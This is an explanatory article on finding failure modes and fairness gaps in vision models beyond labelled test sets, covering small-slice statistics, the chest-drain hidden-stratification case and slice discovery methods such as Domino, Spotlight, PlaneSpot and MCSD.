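# Finding failures and fairness gaps in vision models beyond labelled test sets

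## What a labelled test set can and cannot show

A vision model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns an answer, such as the name of an object, a box around each pedestrian, or whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Developers train it on images that people have labelled with the correct answers. They then test it on labelled images kept out of training, called the held-out test set, and report its average accuracy, which is the share of its answers that match the labels. The test is easy to repeat and lets laboratories compare their models on equal terms. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy on the 50,000 validation images is still the figure that vision papers report most often, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

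Average accuracy on a labelled test set estimates how often a model will be right on new images, provided the test images are drawn independently and at random from the images the model will be used on. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. The average doesn't show where the errors fall. The same 5% error rate may come from failures scattered across unrelated images or from failures on nearly every stop sign in snow.

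People who look for such concentrations of error call the model they are examining the *model under test*, to distinguish it from the helper models, such as captioners and image generators, that many searches use. An *attribute* is a visible property of an image or person that can vary while the correct answer stays the same, such as snow on a stop sign or glasses on a face. A *slice* is a set of images that share a describable property, such as "stop signs in snow". A *failure mode* is a slice on which the model under test errs clearly more often than on comparable images. A *fairness gap* is a difference between groups of people in a stated error measure, such as the share of missed diagnoses.

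### How a bad slice disappears into the average

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and a model errs on 30% of the images in one slice of 100 and on 5% of the rest. It makes 30 errors in the slice and 495 elsewhere, 525 in all. Although the error rate in the slice is six times the rate elsewhere, the slice only raises the average error from 5% to 5.25%.

The quarter-point shift caused by the slice is also smaller than the margin of error for the whole set. When a model errs on a share p of n independent images, the 95% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test) extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side of the measured rate. That is ±0.44 points for the whole set and ±9 points for the slice alone, so the slice's true error rate could be as low as 21% or as high as 39%. Someone who thinks to check the slice can therefore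 establish that something is wrong, but cannot tell whether a repair has lowered the error rate from 30% to 25%.

The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so going from ±9 to ±3 points takes nine times as many images of the slice, or 900. At 1% prevalence, that means labelling 90,000 images. Medical test sets are often much smaller. André and colleagues cite a survey of papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference on models that outline organs or tumours, in which the median sample size was 62 cases. A random sample of 62 is more likely than not to contain no examples of a 1% slice.

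Someone has to choose which subgroups of a labelled test set to check, and there are often too many to check them all. Ten yes-or-no attributes (night or day, rain or dry, glasses or none) already make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If 10,000 images were spread evenly over these, each combination would get fewer than ten, and because real images are spread unevenly, some get even fewer. If a subgroup can also leave some attributes unspecified, such as all images taken at night in the rain, the count rises to 3¹⁰, about 59,000. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) say in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* that balancing a test set over all attributes of interest is typically impractical for this reason. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) take a pragmatic approach in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for comparing subgroups, where the user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine, which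 leaves smaller groups and combinations of more attributes unexamined.

Large accuracy gaps are also hard to interpret when the groups are small. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited gender classifiers on groups defined by combining demographic attributes with lighting and image quality. One model was right on 92.34% of the faces in the UTKFace dataset and on 65.91% in its worst group. The smallest group that can produce 65.91% has 44 images (29 right), so the confidence interval may be as wide as ±14 points. The worst result among many small groups also tends to be low partly by chance. The model is probably weaker on this group, but the 26-point gap probably overstates the difference.

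A model that makes no errors on a slice of the test set may still fail on other images of that kind. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, recommends this approximation for samples above 30. A hundred images without an error are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. For a slice of ten images the approximation is too rough, and the exact bound is 26%.

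The n in these formulas counts independent images, and a test set often has fewer of those than files. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured the share of false detections from a car detector that reads laser scans of the road. Because frames from one drive resemble each other, they counted whole recordings instead of frames. Counted this way, neither KITTI nor nuScenes, two standard driving datasets, was large enough to show that the detector met any of the limits they considered. Similar images may also have inflated the result in *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, which reports a classifier for rare neurological diseases that made no errors on its internal test set. The dataset had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring scans of one patient could have landed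 in both the training and the test images. If they did, the perfect score partly reflects memorisation.

### Three blind spots

Size aside, a test set can miss a failure mode for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A labelled test set may not contain the images on which a model fails. For *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) wanted equal numbers of X-rays for every combination of sex, age band and finding. They drew on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, but had to drop pneumonia because they found only five positive cases in men aged 80 or over. Better analysis of the existing images cannot make up for missing ones, so someone has to collect or generate more.

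A test set can also contain the relevant images but lack labels for what they have in common. CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, came without labels for chest drains, although the tubes are often easy to see. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes using a second classifier to predict which images contain a drain. Such predictions are proxy labels, and the checks on them can be limited. In this case, they were tested on 60 images.

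Even a richly annotated test set can miss groups on which a model performs poorly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector of enlarged hearts on a version of CheXpert with over 80 annotated factors. Accuracy was at least 0.80 in every group defined by those annotations, but an algorithm that grouped the images without the annotations found a group with an accuracy of 0.61. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the algorithm also used the model's own predictions, and the worst group consisted largely of images that the model had called positive. Still, sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model catches, differed by 24 points between two groups whose main recorded property was support devices such as tubes. The recorded factors do not explain this difference, though the smaller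 group's figure has an interval of ±18 points.

Some properties that images share have no name a labeller would use. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped X-rays by how their signal is split between coarse and fine detail. This split can vary with the imaging device and the processing. Classifier performance varied more across these groups than across random groups of the same sizes, sometimes nearly twice as much.

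Finally, a test set can be complete and well labelled but come from the wrong conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was tested on and those it is used on. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a model built at one hospital and used at another, where the patients, tissue staining and image acquisition differ. Performance can drop severely. *Fast and Useful* (2026) reports that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scored 76.7% on ImageNet's own validation images after training on all of ImageNet's training photographs. It scored 65.2% on ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs whose collectors closely followed the original procedure, and 24.4% on sketches of the same classes.

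*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the conditions of a test are "part of the claim itself". An accuracy figure measured on dry roads therefore doesn't establish accuracy in other conditions. Patel and Jung took a filter for uncertain detections, which they had tuned in clear weather or at close range, and applied it in rain and at long range. It let through more false detections than the limit allowed when they treated every frame as independent, but when they counted by recording instead, they had too little data to tell whether it exceeded the limit.

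### The collapsed-lung case

The best-known example of an unlabelled property is the chest drain in X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Untreated, pneumothorax can kill within hours. The drain, a tube that lets the air out, is the common treatment and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Hospitals also X-ray patients after treatment, so many images labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain.

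*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its false alarms and misses and noticed that many of the misses were collapsed lungs without a drain. The dataset had no label for drains, so the radiologist added one to the test images, where 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The team then compared AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC for all collapsed lungs was 0.87, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without.

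The reassuring average came mostly from patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated. The model was much weaker on patients for whom an automatic reading might have made a difference. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the general problem, in which a class contains unrecognised subsets and the larger ones largely determine the score.

The gap in AUC does not by itself prove that the model relies on the drain, because lungs that get a drain may be more badly collapsed, which makes the collapse easier to detect. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives better evidence. It found that classifiers on two datasets were more confident of a pneumothorax when the image showed a drain, in both sexes. Confidence was also higher with a drain among images that showed no pneumothorax, and the severity of the collapse cannot explain that difference.

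Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden subsets. A radiologist can look for them by eye, but the results depend on the radiologist, who is likely to miss rare subsets. Experts can list the subtypes in advance and label test images for each, but this is slow and misses any subtype they did not think of. An algorithm can cluster similar images and compare error rates between clusters. This worked on images of collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one, but it barely separated the subsets in a set of bone X-rays.

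Kale and Bajwa later found a more basic failure on the same diagnosis. They put 6,048 yes-or-no questions about ChestX-ray14 images to five models that answer in text. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detected none of 432 collapsed lungs, and their written explanations described normal lungs without hedging. By the 3/n rule, applied to detections instead of errors, their true detection rate on such images is below about 0.7%.

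The paper's title says that aggregate accuracy hides this, which is only half right for these two models. Their overall accuracy was 53.4% and 51.8% on questions where random guessing scores 50%, so the average already showed a problem. MedGemma-4B is a better example. It had the best average, 69.8%, yet it caught only 38% of the collapsed lungs and wrongly reported atelectasis (a partial collapse of lung tissue) in 68% of the images without it. The labels for each diagnosis already existed, so these failures could be found by breaking the score down by diagnosis, without uncovering a hidden property.

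### Why some slices fail

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) sort the causes of high-error slices into rarity, misleading correlation and wrong labels. Their *DOMINO* is a slice discovery method, an algorithm that searches for high-error slices without a list of which to check.

Rarity causes failures because training adjusts a model to lower its average error, and a subtype that makes up 1% of the training images has little effect on that average. In a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a sensitivity of 98.1% over all 643 fractures but 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures, a less common type. Sensitivity also fell to 90.0% on 38 subtle fractures, which is about four misses. Subtlety is arguably a separate cause, since a subtle fracture is hard to see however many examples the training set holds. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list it separately,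 but the scheme in *DOMINO* has no category for it.

The chest-drain example shows a misleading correlation. The tube and the diagnosis occur together so often that a model can usually get the diagnosis right by detecting the tube. The model then mostly errs by missing collapsed lungs that have no tube and raising false alarms on healthy lungs that have one. A held-out test set from the same source contains the same correlation, so a model that relies on the tube also scores well there.

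A model trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the errors. On the bone X-rays, which are labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a radiologist's review found that 92% of fractures were labelled abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were. The model's AUC on that disease was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. In a test set, wrong labels can make correct predictions count as errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. Volkov and colleagues now estimate that about 12% of ImageNet's validation images are wrongly labelled. They also found that a third of the images have more than one valid label and that 3.8% show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. If a slice of ImageNet has a 15% error rate, it is therefore worth checking the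 labels before attributing the errors to the model.

### What each family of methods needs

Methods for finding failure modes differ mainly in what the user has to supply. Many rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for images or texts. Similar items get similar lists, so two photographs of snowy roads have similar embeddings even if nobody has labelled the snow. A joint image-text model, of which CLIP is the best known, computes embeddings for images and sentences that can be compared with each other. A program can use them to measure how well the words "a stop sign in snow" fit each of 10,000 unlabelled photographs.

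Methods also differ in how much access they need to the model under test. Some need its gradients, which describe how its output would change with a small change to the input. Computing gradients requires the model's internals, which a customer who reaches it through a web service does not have. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox needs no access to the model, only a table of predictions, correct answers and recorded properties. ZOOM, by Luo and colleagues, needs gradients, an image generator, CLIP and a list of attributes to vary, but no labelled test images. *LANCE*, by Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), needs no gradients but starts from labelled images, which a captioning model, a language model and an image editor turn into altered versions. Corruption tests need fewer resources than either ZOOM or LANCE. ImageNet-C, one of the test sets in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), applies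 15 kinds of artificial damage at five severities and keeps the original labels.

| Family of methods | Correct answers | Group or attribute labels | Gradients | Generator | Live data | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing error rates by attribute | Yes | Yes, or proxy labels | No | No | No | Choosing attributes |
| Slice discovery | Yes | No | No | No | No | Viewing and naming slices |
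| Fresh photographs | People supply them | No | No | No | No | High: finding and labelling images |
| Images generated from text | The text implies them | No | No | Yes | No | Checking images |
| Edited images, as in LANCE | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Checking edits |
| Edited images, as in ZOOM | No | Attribute names only | Yes | Yes | No | Choosing attributes, checking edits |
| Corruptions | Yes | No | No | No | No | Little |
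| Adversarial search | Yes | No | Usually | No | No | Little |
| Group audits with missing labels | Yes | A few, or proxy labels | No | No | No | Collecting some true labels |
| Monitoring without new labels | For older images only | No | No | No | Yes | Following up alarms |

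## Grouping errors by visual similarity

Slice discovery methods sort a model's errors into groups that a person can inspect. Most start from the embeddings of labelled images, search for regions where the model errs often, and show the user images from the worst ones. Plain clustering, which groups images by resemblance alone, does this badly because the errors may be a small part of every cluster. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, adding the size of each error to the embedding as one more number often doesn't help either, probably because the hundreds of other numbers outweigh it. Their method, Domino, therefore uses separate terms for the correct answers and the model's predictions when clustering.

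### How Domino forms clusters

Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of a fixed number of clusters and looks for the clusters that make the data most probable. It maximises this quantity, the log-likelihood:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here i runs over the images and j over the clusters.

- P(Sⱼ) is the share of all images that belong to cluster j.
- P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) measures how well the embedding zᵢ of image i fits cluster j. It is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density that peaks at the cluster's average embedding and falls off with distance.
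- P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of the cluster's images whose correct answer is yᵢ, the correct answer for image i.
- P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of the cluster's images for which the model under test gives the answer ŷᵢ, its answer for image i.
- γ (gamma) sets how much the two answer terms count compared with appearance.

The inner sum runs over all clusters because nobody knows in advance which one an image belongs to. A standard algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating each image's membership and recalculating the clusters from those estimates.

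When γ = 0, both answer terms equal 1 and Domino clusters by appearance alone. A larger γ penalises clusters that mix different outcomes, such as missed and recognised stop signs. The default γ is 10.

Four photographs of stop signs can illustrate the effect. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 0 for the two signs in snow and 4 for the two in sunshine, the model misses one sign in each pair, and every cluster has a variance of 1. Two equal clusters can split the images by appearance, with averages of 0 and 4, or by error, with the missed signs in one cluster, the recognised signs in the other, and an average of 2 in both. The correct answer is always "stop sign", so the term for the correct answer is 1 for either split.

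If the clusters follow appearance, each image sits exactly at its cluster's average, but only half the cluster shares its prediction, which multiplies the image's probability by 0.5^γ. If the clusters follow error, all predictions in a cluster agree, but each image lies 2 away from the average, which lowers the Gaussian to e^(−2²/2) ≈ 0.135 of its peak. The remaining factors are nearly equal. At γ = 1, the split by appearance gives the higher probability, with a factor of 0.5 against 0.135. At γ = 10, 0.5^10 is only about 0.001, so the split by error gives the higher probability. The two are about equal at γ = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9.

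In this example the model misses half the signs in either kind of weather, so there is no failure mode to find. At γ = 10 the algorithm still produces a cluster with a 100% error rate, containing one snowy sign and one sunny one. This is less likely with real embeddings, which Domino typically compresses to 128 numbers, because each number on which two images differ adds to the penalty for grouping them. Still, a high error rate inside a cluster is weak evidence of a failure mode by itself, because the algorithm used the errors to build the cluster.

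Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those where the distribution of predicted answers differs most from the distribution of correct answers. A cluster with many errors can still rank low if the errors cancel out. For example, 20 missed signs and 20 false alarms leave the two distributions equal. Domino reduces this risk by starting from clusters that each contain almost only one combination of correct answer and prediction.

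### Choosing a phrase for a cluster

Domino can also suggest what the images in a cluster have in common. It needs a list of candidate phrases and a joint image-text model to embed them. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of ...". For chest X-rays they used text from physicians' reports.

The program averages the embeddings of the images in the cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. It then returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference.

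The subtraction removes what the user already knows. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for stop signs and one for snow. All stop signs average (0.9, 0.1) and a snowy cluster averages (0.9, 0.5), while the phrase "stop sign" is (1, 0) and "snow" is (0, 1). Without subtraction, "stop sign" scores 0.9 and "snow" scores 0.5, so the cluster is named "stop sign". Subtracting the average for all stop signs leaves (0, 0.4), so "snow" scores 0.4 and "stop sign" scores 0. However, Domino always returns a phrase from its list, even if none of them fits.

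### Other ways to search the embeddings

GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters each class separately, using the features the classifier computes just before its output. To catch small groups, it splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary, then uses an automatic score to filter out the spurious ones.

GEORGE found a group of skin lesion photographs that the researchers had not defined beforehand, those of benign lesions that had needed a biopsy. In 70% of runs, it split the benign lesions without a coloured patch on the skin into several clusters, and at least 77% of the lesions in one cluster had needed a biopsy. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the only benign lesions included were those that had needed a biopsy. Clinicians had also found those lesions hard, so their difficulty probably explains part of the gap.

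GEORGE can only divide existing classes, so it misses slices that span several. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) introduces Spotlight, a method that can find such slices. It places a ball in the embedding space, again using the model's own features, and adjusts the ball's centre and size to maximise the average loss inside. The loss grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. An image at distance d from the centre has weight max(1 − τd², 0) in this average, where a larger τ means a smaller ball.

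The weights must add up to at least a minimum, called the spotlight size. Otherwise the ball would shrink onto a few extreme errors. D'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights held too few images to show a pattern and the largest were too broad, so they chose 2% for images. To find the next slice, the program lowers the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

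Spotlight was tested on a classifier of perceived gender using FairFace, a collection of face photographs. The first five groups it found contained mostly side views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The search did not use the dataset's age and race labels, but checking them afterwards confirmed the demographic differences. The results on chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

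*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which reduces the model's features for each image to two numbers and adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third. It then clusters the images of one class and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 100 images with 30 errors scores 9, ahead of a cluster of 10 images with 8 errors, at 6.4. The ranking favours large problems, so a user worried about rare ones may need to read further down the list.

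In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) use linear classifiers instead of clusters. They train one for each class on CLIP embeddings to predict whether the model under test will be right or wrong. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the "failure direction", and images further along it should be harder for the model. To choose a caption, they subtract the embedding of a general caption, such as "a photo of a cat", from that of a more detailed one and check how closely the difference aligns with the failure direction.

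The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out images shows how consistent the errors are. If the classifier can't predict the errors, they probably don't follow a simple pattern that CLIP represents. Domino has no comparable built-in check. But the classifier finds only one direction per class, so when a class has several failure modes, that direction captures the most prominent one.

In one test, Jain and colleagues trained an age classifier on face photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images the method flagged. Its advantage was smaller on ChestX-ray14 images without pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Of the flagged X-rays, 60% had been taken from front to back, a position often used for patients too ill to stand, compared with 38% of all images in the class. But front-to-back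 X-rays made up 55% of the model's actual errors, so listing the errors would have shown almost the same pattern.

### How well Domino finds planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured success by planting failures in existing datasets. They picked an attribute or subclass that the dataset already had labels for and changed the data in one of three ways. For a rare slice, they cut a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class. For a correlation slice, they selected images so that an attribute correlated with the correct answer, with a coefficient from 0.2 to 0.8. For a slice with wrong labels, they corrupted between 1% and 30% of the labels in a subclass.

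They then trained a classifier on each altered dataset and kept the setting if accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted slice. This left 1,235 settings: 984 with photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. The slice discovery methods received the data, the correct answers and the predictions, but not the labels of the planted slice. The main score was precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked images that belong to the planted slice.

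Every test setting contained a planted slice, a group of images on which the model was known to be less accurate. Domino identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed nearly two thirds of them, if Domino finds no slices, that is weak evidence that a model has no failure modes.

Domino produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings, according to the abstract. In the detailed results, which cover only photographs and count synonyms as correct, the rate was 34.7% for rare slices, 41.0% for correlation slices and 39.0% for slices with wrong labels. The right name was among the top ten phrases in roughly half the cases, so it helps to read past the first suggestion.

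Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested a baseline that uses no embeddings. It sorts images into the cells of the confusion matrix, a table that compares the correct answers with the model's answers. One cell might hold all the images of collapsed lungs that the model classified as healthy. On correlation slices in photographs, this baseline beat Domino.

The chest-drain example helps explain why. When a model relies on the drain, the confusion-matrix cell of missed collapsed lungs is already close to the slice without drains, so clustering has little to add. Correlation slices make up more than half the benchmark (706 of 1,235 settings). Domino did much better on rare slices and slices with wrong labels in photographs, where its mean precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method. It makes sense to look through the confusion matrix before clustering.

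### Why these scores can mislead

A benchmark of this kind can only include planted slices for which a dataset already has labels. If a method finds a real failure mode that nobody annotated, the finding counts as a mistake. Yet people use slice discovery to find such unlabelled properties, since for an annotated attribute they could simply compare error rates. The planted slices also tend to have short names, which may favour methods built on CLIP, since CLIP was trained on images with captions.

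Eyuboglu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and added settings with simulated predictions. In these settings, errors outside the planted slice are random, so there is probably no other failure mode to find. This makes the scoring fairer, but the planted slices still come from existing annotations.

Precision-at-10 also does not measure how much of a slice a method has found. Plumb and colleagues point to an example in the Domino paper where the planted slice was "people wearing glasses" and the method returned images of men wearing glasses. All of these images belong to the planted slice, so the score is high, but a user could wrongly conclude that the model has a gender bias.

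Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers with one to three planted failure modes on simple generated images of coloured shapes, so that they would know every failure mode of each model. They counted a failure mode as found if at least 80% of its images fell into clusters where at least 80% of the images belonged to that failure mode. All the methods they tested did worse as the number of failure modes grew, often because they merged two into one cluster. In most of the merged cases they inspected for PlaneSpot, the failure modes were clearly separate in the embedding, so the clustering step was at fault. Most earlier tests had planted only one failure mode per model, which probably made the methods look better than they are.

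Even this design has a weakness, because nobody knows how closely planted failures resemble natural ones. Plumb and colleagues planted failures by mislabelling all training images of a certain kind, which rarely happens in practice. When they left those images out of training instead, the classifiers learned none of the 50 sets of intended failures.

### A measure that needs no annotated slices

In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (AAAI 2026), Yu, Zou and colleagues propose scoring slices without annotations. Their measure, manifold compactness, takes each image in a slice, counts how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space are also in the slice, and averages these counts. The score ranges from 0, when no image has a neighbour in the slice, to 10.

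Compactness was tested on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 annotated attributes. A narrow group such as blond men should be more coherent than all blond people or all men. Compactness ranked every such pair correctly, but variance, a common measure of spread, got some wrong.

Yu and colleagues also built a slice discovery method, MCSD, that maximises compactness directly. It gives each of n images a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

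Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn.

In this formula, lᵢ is the loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the ten nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards errors, and the second rewards images that lie close together. Raising λ favours coherence, which is the opposite of the effect of raising Domino's γ. The parameter α caps the share of the data in the slice.

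Since MCSD needs only losses, it also works for models that locate objects. On a driving dataset, it found a slice of pedestrian images whose sampled examples were all taken at night. The detector's average precision, a standard score for finding and locating objects, was 53.8% on this slice and 71.4% overall. Domino and PlaneSpot can't handle this task because they need class predictions.

Compactness still depends on the embedding, so if CLIP places two different kinds of image side by side, a slice that mixes them will look coherent. MCSD's high compactness scores are also unsurprising, because the method maximises compactness. Better evidence comes from 886 public settings of the Domino benchmark, where MCSD had the highest precision-at-10 for all three kinds of slice, although that test relies on annotations that Yu and colleagues criticise.

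The table compares the methods in two tests. The first two columns give the share of planted failure modes each method found. For the photographs, Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

| Method | Coloured shapes (Plumb and colleagues) | Photographs (Plumb and colleagues) | Precision-at-10 on correlation, rare and wrong-label slices (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 36%, 53%, 52% |
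| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 32%, 29%, 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 26%, 18%, 29% |
| MCSD | Not tested | Not tested | 47%, 61%, 61% |

PlaneSpot comes first in one test and last in the other. In each test the researchers' own method won. Domino also mostly won in its own benchmark, as did CB-SLICE, a method based on named concepts by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026). The rankings are too unstable to justify relying on a single method. The drop from shapes to photographs, despite the easier thresholds, is more informative. Plumb and colleagues also tested a fourth method, Barlow, which uses a decision tree and fell from 43% to 9%. All four methods found fewer than half the planted failure modes in photographs.

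### Settings, warning signs and cost

The choice of embedding limits what any of these methods can find, because clustering cannot separate images whose embeddings are too similar. The evidence on which embedding is best is mixed. For classifiers trained on photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP and BiT, a network trained on images alone, did equally well. Both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points of precision-at-10. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, where the classifier relies on a misleading attribute and its own features must therefore encode that attribute.

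The best features to use with GEORGE depended on the dataset. With the classifier's own features, its best cluster for blond men in CelebA contained 88% of them, but only 14% of the cluster's images were blond men. With BiT embeddings, 93% of the best cluster's images were blond men, and it contained 68% of them. The classifier's own features worked better on the other three datasets. It is therefore worth running the search with both a general embedding and the model's own features when the user has access to the model's internals.

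Specialised images may need a specialised embedding. For chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained joint models on 89,651 images paired with radiologists' reports. In tests with simulated predictions, the better model reached a precision-at-10 of 0.765, compared with 0.695 for the best embedding from images alone. A team without such reports would have to use a general embedding.

Too few clusters can merge different failure modes, while too many make the error rate in each cluster noisy. If 10,000 images fall evenly into 25 clusters, each has 400 images, and an error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about ±3 points. With 250 clusters of 40 images, the margin is about ±9 points, and some clusters will look bad by chance. Clustering may not work at all when classes are very small. GEORGE, for example, failed on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class.

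The best γ also varies, and tuning it directly requires known failure modes. On coloured shapes, Plumb and colleagues found that Domino discovered 48% of failure modes at γ = 5, 72% at γ = 10 and 60% at γ = 20. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the images in a slice have nothing visible in common and raising it when the slices don't have high error rates. Incoherent slices at every γ suggest that the embedding misses the relevant property or that the errors have no common cause.

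Average performance can hide differences between settings. Spotlight found 88% of failure modes on the shapes with either of two minimum sizes, but how well it found broad and narrow ones depended on the size. Trying several settings and keeping the slices that recur is safer than searching for one best value. A slice is less trustworthy if it disappears when the program starts from different random numbers.

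A slice's error rate should be measured on images that were not used to find the slice. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% makes the model seem to fail on all such images. Finding the slice on one half of the labelled data and measuring its error rate on the other half avoids this problem. A person can also write down what the slice seems to show and test the model on new images that fit the description.

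These methods need little computing time. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), a longer version of the MCSD paper, reports times of 26 seconds for Domino, 45 for PlaneSpot, 93 for Spotlight and 171 for MCSD on 16,811 CelebA images. Looking at the results takes longer, since 20 images from each of 25 clusters make 500 images. Some apparent errors will also turn out to be wrong labels. For example, D'Eon and colleagues found that an ImageNet photograph of a squirrel holding a slice of pizza had the official label "pizza".

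Labelling is usually the largest cost, since every method here needs the correct label for every image it searches. The training images are already labelled, but a model often fits them almost perfectly and makes too few errors to cluster. In a new set of 3,000 labelled images, a slice that makes up 1% of the set has about 30 examples. If the model gets a third of them wrong, the method has about ten errors from which to find the pattern.

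## Describing images by attributes and comparing error rates

Attribute-based methods describe every labelled image with readable tags, such as "snow", "night" or "partly hidden", and then search for combinations of tags on which the model under test errs often. Every slice they return therefore comes with a description, whereas clustering finds a group of errors first and leaves someone to work out what its images have in common.

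In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) argue for this order because images with similar embeddings may share few properties that people can name. When they compared CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs, two photographs that shared at least five annotated attributes were farther apart than two random photographs 34% of the time. The figure would be 50% if shared attributes made no difference.

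### Where the tags come from

An expert list suits a system whose makers have written down the conditions it must handle. The car industry calls these conditions an operational design domain. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Systematic Weakness Detector (SWD), which starts from such a list. For pedestrians, the list includes age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. CLIP then picks the best-fitting option for each attribute, using a crop of each pedestrian instead of the whole street scene.

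PRIME does not need a list of attributes because it tags photographs with the Recognize Anything Model, a network trained on captioned images. It then pools the tags for each class and drops the rare ones, which leaves about 100 per class. However, a tag does not specify which object it describes, so "white" on a photograph of a fox may refer to the fox or the background.

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, prompt GPT, a language model that also accepts images, for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as sharpness. They also show it pairs of images from the dataset and ask what differs, and they ask which properties could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT then creates a fixed set of tags for each attribute and assigns one to every image. The fixed sets address a problem in the earlier HiBug, where the tags for "wheel" mixed shapes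 with colours.

### Searching combinations without checking them all

There can quickly be too many attribute combinations to check one by one. A search that starts from the worst single tags can miss failures, because accuracy may be much lower on a combination than on any of its tags alone. In one of PRIME's examples, a classifier recognised 86.23% of apes but only 41.88% of those with the tags "black", "hang" and "branch". On new images, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, 55% to 56% with any two and 69% to 73% with any one.

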